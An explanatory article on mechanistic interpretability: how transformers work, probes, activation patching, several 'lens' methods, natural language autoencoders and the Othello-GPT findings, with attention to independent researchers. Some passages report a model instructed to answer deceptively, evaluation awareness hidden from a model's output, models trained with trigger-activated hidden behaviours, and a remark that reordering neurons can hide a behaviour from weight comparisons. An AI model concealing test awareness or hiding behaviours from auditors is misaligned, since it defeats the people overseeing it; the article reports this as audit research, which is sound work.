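# What volunteer and independent researchers have contributed to mechanistic interpretability

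## What mechanistic interpretability is, and who does it outside the labs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work on the inside. A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns its abilities from data. Its developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures the trained network follows and mostly do not know them. Researchers in this field try to recover those procedures from the network's internal numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

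Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several have interpretability teams, but much of the work comes from people no lab employs, such as volunteers who meet on a chat server, researchers living on six-month stipends, and fellows on short mentored programmes. They rarely have access to the internals of the labs' commercial models, so most study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

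### How a transformer picks the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

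Inside the network, each token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. At the start this list holds only a learned code for the token and, in many models, for its place in the text. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how a verb late in a sentence can take account of its subject. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, works on each position alone. Neither part overwrites the list; each reads it, computes something and adds the result. In the form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, the stream after layer l is

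h(l) = h(l−1) + A(l) + M(l),

where A(l) and M(l) are the additions from attention and from the feed-forward part. After the last layer the network rescales the list and multiplies it by a table with one row for each vocabulary token. That gives each token a score. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

These additions make the model easier to study. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) explains that the final list is the starting list plus everything the layers added, so a researcher can measure how much a given part raised or lowered a given word's score. The rescaling step complicates the sum slightly, but researchers can still break it down this way.

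### Reading a network and intervening on it

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one point while it processes an input, such as the residual stream at layer 20 over the last token of a question. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the reading along a direction is the sum of each entry of the activation times the matching entry of the direction. Researchers have often found that one direction stands for one concept.

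Researchers look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons, the individual entries in a layer's list, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with residual streams of 512 and 1,024 entries, far fewer than the concepts a language model has to tell apart. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and a network that treats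 negative readings as zero loses nothing. If two are active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

A probe is a small classifier for reading a property off a model's activations. To build a linear probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on many true and many false statements, saves the activation at the same place each time, and fits a weighted sum that comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the sum also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth. But the probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses this information to make predictions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this as a main limitation of the method.

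To test for cause, a researcher changes an activation in the middle of a run and watches the output. The researcher can delete the part of the activation that lies along a direction, add more of it, or swap in an activation from a different input, which is called activation patching. For example, a model given the text "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". The researcher runs the model on the same text with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saves an activation, and pastes it into the same spot in a run on the original text. If the answer changes to "Vanessa", that activation carried the name.

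*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) found that much of what a truth probe detected in a model's activations had little effect on the model's answers. The team used an existing probe and an open-weight model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer factual statements deceptively. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few of a large set of learned features, here 16,384. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13 percent of the model's answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing equal numbers of features that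 ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When the team made the rankings on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only features shrank to 12 percent against 8.5. The experiment covered only one probe on one model.

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability if it studies a model's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. A probe alone doesn't meet the second condition, but it does once someone uses the probe's direction to intervene on the model.

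### Two communities, one subject

Many researchers use the term more loosely than that, for historical reasons. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles about image-recognition networks, to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered for an answer. The programme was new in computer vision. But by 2021, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah's group had moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, and researchers in natural language processing had already been analysing the insides of those networks since at least 2016. They had run a popular workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018, and had already argued over correlation versus causation and over whether single neurons are worth studying.

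The newcomers differed from the older community more in culture than in methods. Many came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that advanced AI might endanger humanity and that understanding it would lower the risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up AI development. Many in the older community did not know this work existed. When it began to reach academic conferences, several of them, including Belinkov, publicly complained that it ignored years of earlier papers or reinvented their tools. For example, a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading newcomer, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its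 first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

They count four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the loosest covers all interpretability research. Another depends on the researchers' social circle, not their methods. The split has since narrowed, and Saphra is an author of the 2026 survey, which traces the field's origins to before the 1980s. The history still matters when judging the work of volunteers and fellows, because so many of them entered through the newer community, where an idea could look original to everyone even though it was several years old.

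### Volunteers, grantees and fellows

The best-known volunteer community is EleutherAI. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open copy of OpenAI's GPT-3. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023 because, according to its *Year two preface*, most contributors could not keep up research on top of a forty-hour job. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers, and its server makes little distinction between the two. Its *Building the Global Research Community* counts more than 150 community researchers in a wider circle around them. Someone named on an EleutherAI paper may therefore be a salaried employee or a volunteer who contributed in the evenings.

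Other people do the work full-time on grants. An important source of this money has been the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. In its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list $35,000 for six months of independent interpretability research by Sviatoslav Chalnev, then $40,000 for another six. Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. Matthias Dellago, a master's student, got $25,907 for six months' work on attention, and Thomas Kwa got $75,000 for six months on interpretability and control. The fund turned down about four in five applications, and in the same period it raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability because other funders and employers had become interested.

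Fellows have a mentor and a fixed end date. MATS, a non-profit, runs a 12-week fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it pays fellows $6,400 a month and provides housing, meals and, for technical projects, up to $16,000 a month of computing. Applicants choose a "stream" under one or more mentors, some of whom work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. LASR Labs in London puts participants in teams of three or four for 13 weeks, gives each person £15,000 to live on, and expects one paper from each team.

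Anthropic runs the third programme, the Fellows Program. The company said at launch that fellows would not officially be its employees, and they work mostly with open models and public interfaces. Cohorts starting in May and July 2026 received 3,850 dollars a week and about 15,000 dollars a month for computing. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and fellowships now last four months. Anthropic says that its researchers pitch project ideas, that fellows choose one and shape it with them, and that over 35 percent of past fellows went on to join the company. Fellows are less independent than volunteers or grantees, because their research questions may well have come from inside the lab.

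These groups differ from university researchers, whose projects belong to a department or a supervisor's programme, and from the salaried staff of non-profit institutes and start-ups. People move between these categories, though. MATS says its alumni helped found Apollo Research and Timaeus, both of which now employ interpretability researchers.

A single paper can have authors from most of these groups. The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists Hoagy Cunningham under EleutherAI and MATS, Aidan Ewart under EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Logan Riggs (Logan Smith in the grant list) under EleutherAI alone, Robert Huben with no affiliation, and Lee Sharkey under Apollo Research. The payout report by Zhang and colleagues also shows grants to Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs, which do not appear in the paper's affiliations. The paper by Tiwari and colleagues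 is more mixed, with four of its six authors listing a high school, one listing Google, and the senior author listed as "Independent". Printed affiliations are a rough guide, but they are the only label readers can check on nearly every paper.

### Telling a lasting contribution from a popular one

The most basic test of a finding is whether other people have reproduced it. Reproduction matters more than usual in mechanistic interpretability because, as Barez and colleagues put it, researchers often validate methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing. Rerunning the original code on the original model is the weakest form of reproduction, and a different team getting the same result on a different model is much stronger evidence.

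It also matters how the claim fared under that testing. It may have been refuted, or it may have survived in a narrower form. "This direction represents truth" might become "this direction separates true from false in short factual sentences", which is less exciting but still useful. Who used the result, and for what, matters too. A team takes more risk by relying on a method to audit a model before release than by mentioning it in a paper's introduction.

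The hardest question is whether a result would have appeared soon anyway, though the timing of similar work gives some evidence. When an independent group and a lab publish much the same idea at around the same time, as happened with sparse autoencoders in 2023, the case that either was indispensable is weaker.

Citation counts are the usual shortcut for judging research, and they mostly measure how much others have used it. MATS reports more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. Its earlier call for the summer 2026 programme gave 160 papers and 7,800 citations. Citations more than doubled while the number of papers grew by about a third, but some of that increase surely comes from more people in the field writing papers that need references. A citation from a paper that refutes a result counts the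 same as one from a paper that builds on it. Counts also tend to miss work that stayed on forums, and they undervalue older language-processing papers that newcomers did not know to cite.

Download counts have a similar problem. EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models, which is good evidence that people want open models. But the figure doesn't separate interpretability researchers from hobbyists or automated scripts, or show what anyone learned from the models.

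## Translating a model's internal states into words

A probe detects only the property its designer chose. A probe for truth, for example, doesn't show whether the same activation also encodes the name of a city or the next step in a sum. Other methods don't require researchers to choose a property in advance. They translate an activation into words, usually a ranked list of vocabulary tokens and, in newer work, whole sentences.

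### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest of these methods came from a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist and posted it on LessWrong in 2020. At the end of a run, a transformer rescales its residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, the table with one row for each token. Nostalgebraist applied the same two operations to the stream in the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers did not exist. For the stream h(l) after layer l,

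logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l))),

where norm is the model's own final rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix. "Logit" is the usual word for a token's score before softmax. The method needs no training, so anyone who has a model's parameters can use it at once.

Suppose a stream held only two numbers and the vocabulary only three words, with the rows (1, 0) for "Mars", (0, 1) for "red" and (−1, 0) for "dog". Without the rescaling, a middle-layer activation of (2, 1) gives scores of 2 for "Mars", 1 for "red" and −2 for "dog", which softmax turns into probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 percent. The researcher would conclude that the activation is most related to Mars.

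In real models, the list can show a step that never appears in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the logit lens at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a question that the model could answer with "red" only by working out that the planet was Mars. Until about 58 percent of the way through the network, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In the later layers, it put "Mars" at the top and then "red".

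The logit lens fails in middle layers because it assumes they store a concept along the direction the output uses for the matching word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. Earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use.

Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, documented the problem and proposed a repair. They found that the logit lens favours certain tokens and fails altogether on some open-weight models, such as BLOOM and OPT. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, one of EleutherAI's models, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Their tuned lens adds an affine map, which is a matrix T(l) and a constant vector b(l), for each layer:

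tuned lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(T(l) h(l) + b(l))).

They fit the map by running the model on ordinary text with its parameters frozen and adjusting T(l) and b(l) until the result came as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The eight authors include Logan Smith, one of the grant recipients from the previous section.

The tuned lens gave sensible predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens had failed, and its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. Three years later, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed the advantage on Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens came closer to the model's final output at every depth than any other lens they tested.

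But the tuned lens, though more reliable than the logit lens at predicting what a model will write next, is a worse guide to how the model gets there. On the Mars question, it ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the network and moved "Mars" down the list. In roughly the first third of the layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

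### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a change in a middle layer affects the output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. One could fill this table by running a model on a passage, slightly changing one entry of the residual stream at layer l, recording how much every entry of the final layer's stream changes at that token and all later ones, and repeating this for each entry. The researchers instead get the same numbers by working backward through the network from the final layer.

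They then average the tables over the positions in a passage and over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, which leaves one square matrix J(l) for each layer. The lens multiplies the activation by this matrix and applies the usual last steps:

J-lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) h(l))).

If J(l) leaves every activation unchanged, this is the logit lens. If the later layers in the toy example swap the two numbers on average, J(l) turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), and the top word is "red" instead of "Mars".

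The averaging matters because one passage's table mixes a concept's general effect with how that passage uses it. The average shows which words a stronger version of the activation would make more likely across many contexts. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, uses the name Michael Jordan to illustrate why counting later positions also matters. At the token "Jordan", a model already retrieves the fact that he played basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions.

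The most persuasive results come from interventions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Each word has its own direction at each layer, so Gurnee and colleagues could swap the activation's readings along the "spider" and "ant" directions, which changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

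Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 percent. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that the network computes the animal first and uses it to find the number.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that the words the J-lens finds act like a global workspace. In neuroscience, a global workspace is the small amount of information that many brain processes can use at once, for speech and deliberate reasoning, while everything else runs automatically. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that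 language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

They also split the activation patterns for various concepts into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed which item the model reported thinking of in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

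Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues assessed the comparison with the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark but also listed differences. The J-lens finds about 25 active concepts at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four. Dehaene and Naccache suspect many of the 25 are facets of the same idea. The brain also sustains its workspace with feedback loops, which are largely absent from a transformer. Nanda thinks the method's value doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

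#### Objections to the J-lens

Some of the J-lens's limits come from how it is built. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. It ranks words by score but doesn't show how they are related, so a list might include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without connecting them. At some positions the top words make no sense to a human reader, and in the first third of the network they are mostly unintelligible.

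The J-lens also improves on the logit lens less than its new name might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens "quite useful in practice" and write that it captures much of the same structure, with somewhat lower reliability. They compared the two on six kinds of prompt, scoring how high each ranked a known intermediate word. The J-lens did better on all six, but only modestly on two-step questions and on passages that hint at an unnamed concept. Its advantage was clearer on arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and foreign-language prompts, and its directions had much larger effects when the team intervened on them. The tuned lens came last, and they found it less useful than the other two.

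Nanda sees the J-lens mainly as a source of hypotheses. He expects many false positives and thinks interventions with it may magnify the errors in its directions. One LessWrong commenter tested whether a released lens for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B could detect when a model had silently followed a hint, using criteria fixed in advance. An auditor gains little from a lens unless it does better than reading the transcript. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only word frequencies, and the gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had required.

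Replications by others have given mixed results. Anthropic shared a draft with Nanda, who reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he was mentoring through MATS. They needed only 25 passages to fit the lens. They also found that on ambiguous sentences, the lens often returned Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence", and that pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda describes this new finding as preliminary.

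An independent attempt to apply the J-lens to GPT-2, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019, failed. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers compared, and fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. This measure is somewhat unfair, because the J-lens isn't designed to predict the output, and it was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting it on Sonnet 4.5. But the J-lens also did worse on a task where, in theory, it should do better. The method may work only on larger models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the structure they found changes with size.

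### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The noise in the early layers could mean that those layers hold nothing a model could put into words, or that the J-lens fails to detect what they hold. By October 2026, two modified lenses had produced evidence for the second explanation.

The R-lens, which its developers published on the Alignment Forum, changes only the backward calculation that produces J(l) and leaves the model's own computation unchanged. Errors build up as the backward calculation passes through successive layers, so the R-lens borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to its causes. It treats the factor in each rescaling step and the multiplier from each neuron's activation function as constants. Where the network multiplies two branches together, the R-lens splits the credit evenly between them instead of counting it twice.

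They measured how often a known intermediate word appeared among each lens's top ten words. The R-lens beat the J-lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures tested. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. One example used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where sushi originated. At the word "sushi", the R-lens produced "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't produce it until layer 14.

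The team then deleted the direction for the intermediate word on 30 two-step questions. Deleting the R-lens version lowered accuracy more than deleting the J-lens version on nearly every model. Early layers therefore hold some content of this kind, and the model uses it. For most purposes, though, the R-lens's advantage is only that it finds concepts earlier, since the J-lens usually finds the same ones a few layers later. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, fitted with the same recipe that Nanda's group used.

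Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, went on to develop the J++ lens. Kola Ayonrinde led the work as a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic employee and one of the inventors of the J-lens. They started from the observation that some token positions contribute very noisy sensitivities, which an average over all positions mixes in with the good ones. So they group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each, and combine them with learned weights:

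J++(l) = w₁J₁(l) + w₂J₂(l) + … + w₈J₈(l).

The weights come from questions with a known hidden step, such as asking how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters that give poor lists get small or negative weights. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward rules and filters out some spurious tokens. It is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to use than the J-lens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either of its predecessors.

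Because they fitted the weights on questions with hidden steps, a test on a different kind of task is more informative. Petrowitsch and colleagues, at Western University and Vanderbilt, provided one in November 2026. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours, each switched on by a trigger in the prompt. They subtracted the original model's weights from the altered ones, extracted the main directions of the difference and translated them into tokens with each lens. The J++ lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens in all 12 settings, and higher than the J-lens in 11. It placed such a word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings.

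When they applied the lens to differences in activations instead of weights, the results were mixed. Their score also depends on knowing which word to look for, which a real auditor would not know. An attacker can also hide a behaviour from the weight comparison by reordering the network's neurons. Still, this is a stronger test of the lens than more questions of the kind used to fit it would be.

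*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (August 2026) found that most of the J-lens's signal is in a small fraction of position pairs. It proposes keeping only the strongest pairs and discarding the rest as noise, whereas the J++ lens sorts positions by the kind of activation found there.

### Training a model to describe activations

A second line of work trains a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a ranked list. The first versions used questions with known answers. If a model has just processed a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, researchers know what its activations should contain. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues wrote questions about the prompt and trained a second model to answer them from the activations alone. Karvonen and colleagues, who call such models activation oracles, found that the answers improve if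 the second model is first trained to reconstruct the original text from the activations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a basic weakness of this approach is that researchers can train an oracle only on activations whose contents they already know. The most important cases in an audit are those where nobody knows the contents, so the oracle has to generalise from a narrow set of examples.

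Their own method, which they published at Anthropic in May 2026, needs no such answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. The training objective is to minimise the average of

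‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z the verbalizer's text and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess. If the text leaves out something important about h, the guess should be worse.

Simply pairing two copies of the model doesn't work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. The team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages of text. They trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. They then trained both parts together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce the reconstruction error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. This objective alone would not guarantee readable text, so a penalty discourages the verbalizer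 from drifting away from its earlier style of writing.

They scored the result by the share of variance explained, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The warm-up usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised that to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Slava Chalnev, the independent researcher whose grants the previous section listed, developed a closely related version of this method at about the same time as Anthropic, with a verbalizer, a reconstructor, a supervised warm-up and reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of it while writing their paper and credit him with arriving at it independently. Their work was larger in scale and went further in testing the method for audits. They released code, along with trained NLAs for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for interpretability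 tools, hosts the NLAs.

#### Results, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The team edited the descriptions to test whether they are connected to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned "rabbit", which the model went on to use as its rhyme. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed the rest of the text to match, converted both versions back to activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd, which suggests the edit did not produce a coherent new plan.

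Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. In one of these cases, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and suggested that the user's first language was really Russian. The investigators checked this hypothesis against the training data and confirmed it, finding examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

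The other main use was to detect evaluation awareness, where a model's activations represent a situation as a test but its written output never mentions one. No one can check such readings directly against what the model represents, so the team checked whether they changed as expected. Readings of evaluation awareness were more common on test transcripts than on real conversations, and became less common when the team made the tests more realistic. According to a summary on the technology site Noqta, the NLAs flagged evaluation awareness in about 16 percent of tests involving destructive coding actions and 26 percent of prompts from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

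Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI agent and asked it to find out what was wrong with a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. The agent found the cause more often than agents with other tools did, even though it had no access to the training data that caused the problem. Noqta reports a success rate of 12 to 15 percent with NLAs and under 3 percent with the other tools.

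The greatest risk is that the descriptions are partly invented and can include plainly false claims about the text. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Training may penalize this error only slightly, because an invented king from the right dynasty can still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. A high reconstruction score is therefore evidence for the description as a whole, but not for each sentence in it.

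If a description of a model's internal state mentions a king who isn't in the passage, readers can catch the error by checking the passage, but they can't check a claim about what the model is planning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes and confirm anything important by another method, such as intervening on the model or inspecting its training data.

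## Evidence of a board model inside Othello-GPT

Board games make it easier to check claims about what a network's activations contain, because the moves so far determine the position exactly. Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess as a test for this reason in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). Their models learned to predict legal moves and seemed to keep track of the board, but the researchers did not look for the board inside the network.

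Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, took that step with Othello, which has simpler rules. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares far from the new disc, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

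### The original experiment

The researchers, at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, trained a small transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They did not give the network, which they called Othello-GPT, the rules, the state of the board, or even the information that C4 is next to B4.

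On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation can't explain this. Another network was trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, about a quarter of all games, and its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4 percent at the best layer, while non-linear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, got this down to 1.7 percent. A non-linear probe might work out the board itself from the list of moves, so the team also tried both kinds on an untrained network, where both were wrong at least 25 percent of the time. The non-linear probes' low error therefore depended on the network's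 training and not just on the probes.

To test whether the network uses this information, they picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe classified its disc as the other colour. They did this in every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers would otherwise restore traces of the old board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

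This was strong evidence that the network computes the board state and uses it to choose moves. Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way", but later work contradicted this.

### Why "mine" and "theirs" made the difference

The second claim mattered beyond Othello because much of mechanistic interpretability assumes that networks store concepts as directions. If a network could store and compute with the state of 64 squares in some other form, researchers would have to doubt many of their tools. Neel Nanda thought the original techniques were powerful enough to mislead, and he suspected that the network used a simpler representation.

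In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda described a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Because the players alternate, both cases mean that D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. Using a probe, he later found that the neuron also required C0, the next square on the same diagonal (he numbered the rows from 0), to be empty. Together, these three conditions make C0 a legal move.

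The network was therefore recording "mine" and "theirs", and a linear probe for black and white cannot recover colour from that. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, a relationship called exclusive-or. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum,

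a·m + b·t + c,

and has to make it positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives 2c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to 2c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A probe with a hidden layer can compute an exclusive-or, and Nanda suspected that this was what the original non-linear probes had learned to do.

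The linear probes were still right about 80 percent of the time because empty squares are easy to detect. About 47 percent of squares are empty over the course of a game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed between black and white for the rest would be right about 73 percent of the time.

Nanda trained a linear probe only on black's turns, when "black" and "mine" (the player to move) are the same, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. When he swapped its two colour labels, it also worked fairly well on white's turns. He could then edit the model's internal board by reversing the sign of the activation's component along a single direction, without adjusting the activation step by step. He called the edits the weakest part of the work, since he had tried only a handful of cases and some needed tuning.

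Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes for black, white and empty. To edit a square, they added its direction to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + α·p,

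where x is the activation, p the probe's direction for the new state of the square and α the strength of the edit. Over 1,000 positions this gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the original method and 2.72 with no edit.

They also found attention heads that attend only to the player's own moves, or only to the opponent's, and a separate set of directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped. These findings fit the "mine" and "theirs" account and partly explain how the network computes the board state in those terms.

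#### Who did this work

Nanda had a job in the field but did the core work in his spare time, in about 20 hours over a weekend, using a network, data and code that academics had released. The write-up took much longer. His post carries a disclaimer that it was a personal project and not the work of his employer. The paper that followed gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind, and his co-authors were Andrew Lee at the University of Michigan and Martin Wattenberg at Harvard. Wattenberg had also co-written the original study. Nanda had discovered the linear representation and the simple edits, and Lee ran all the experiments in the paper, including those on flipped discs.

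Someone else might soon have found the same thing. Nanda later learned that Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation in a discussion with Wattenberg, who had expected a non-linear one. Haoxing Du had also found the distinction between a player's own pieces and the opponent's when analyzing networks that play Go. Nanda's main contribution was to test the idea on a case that seemed to contradict it.

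### Replications, and an independent study of chess

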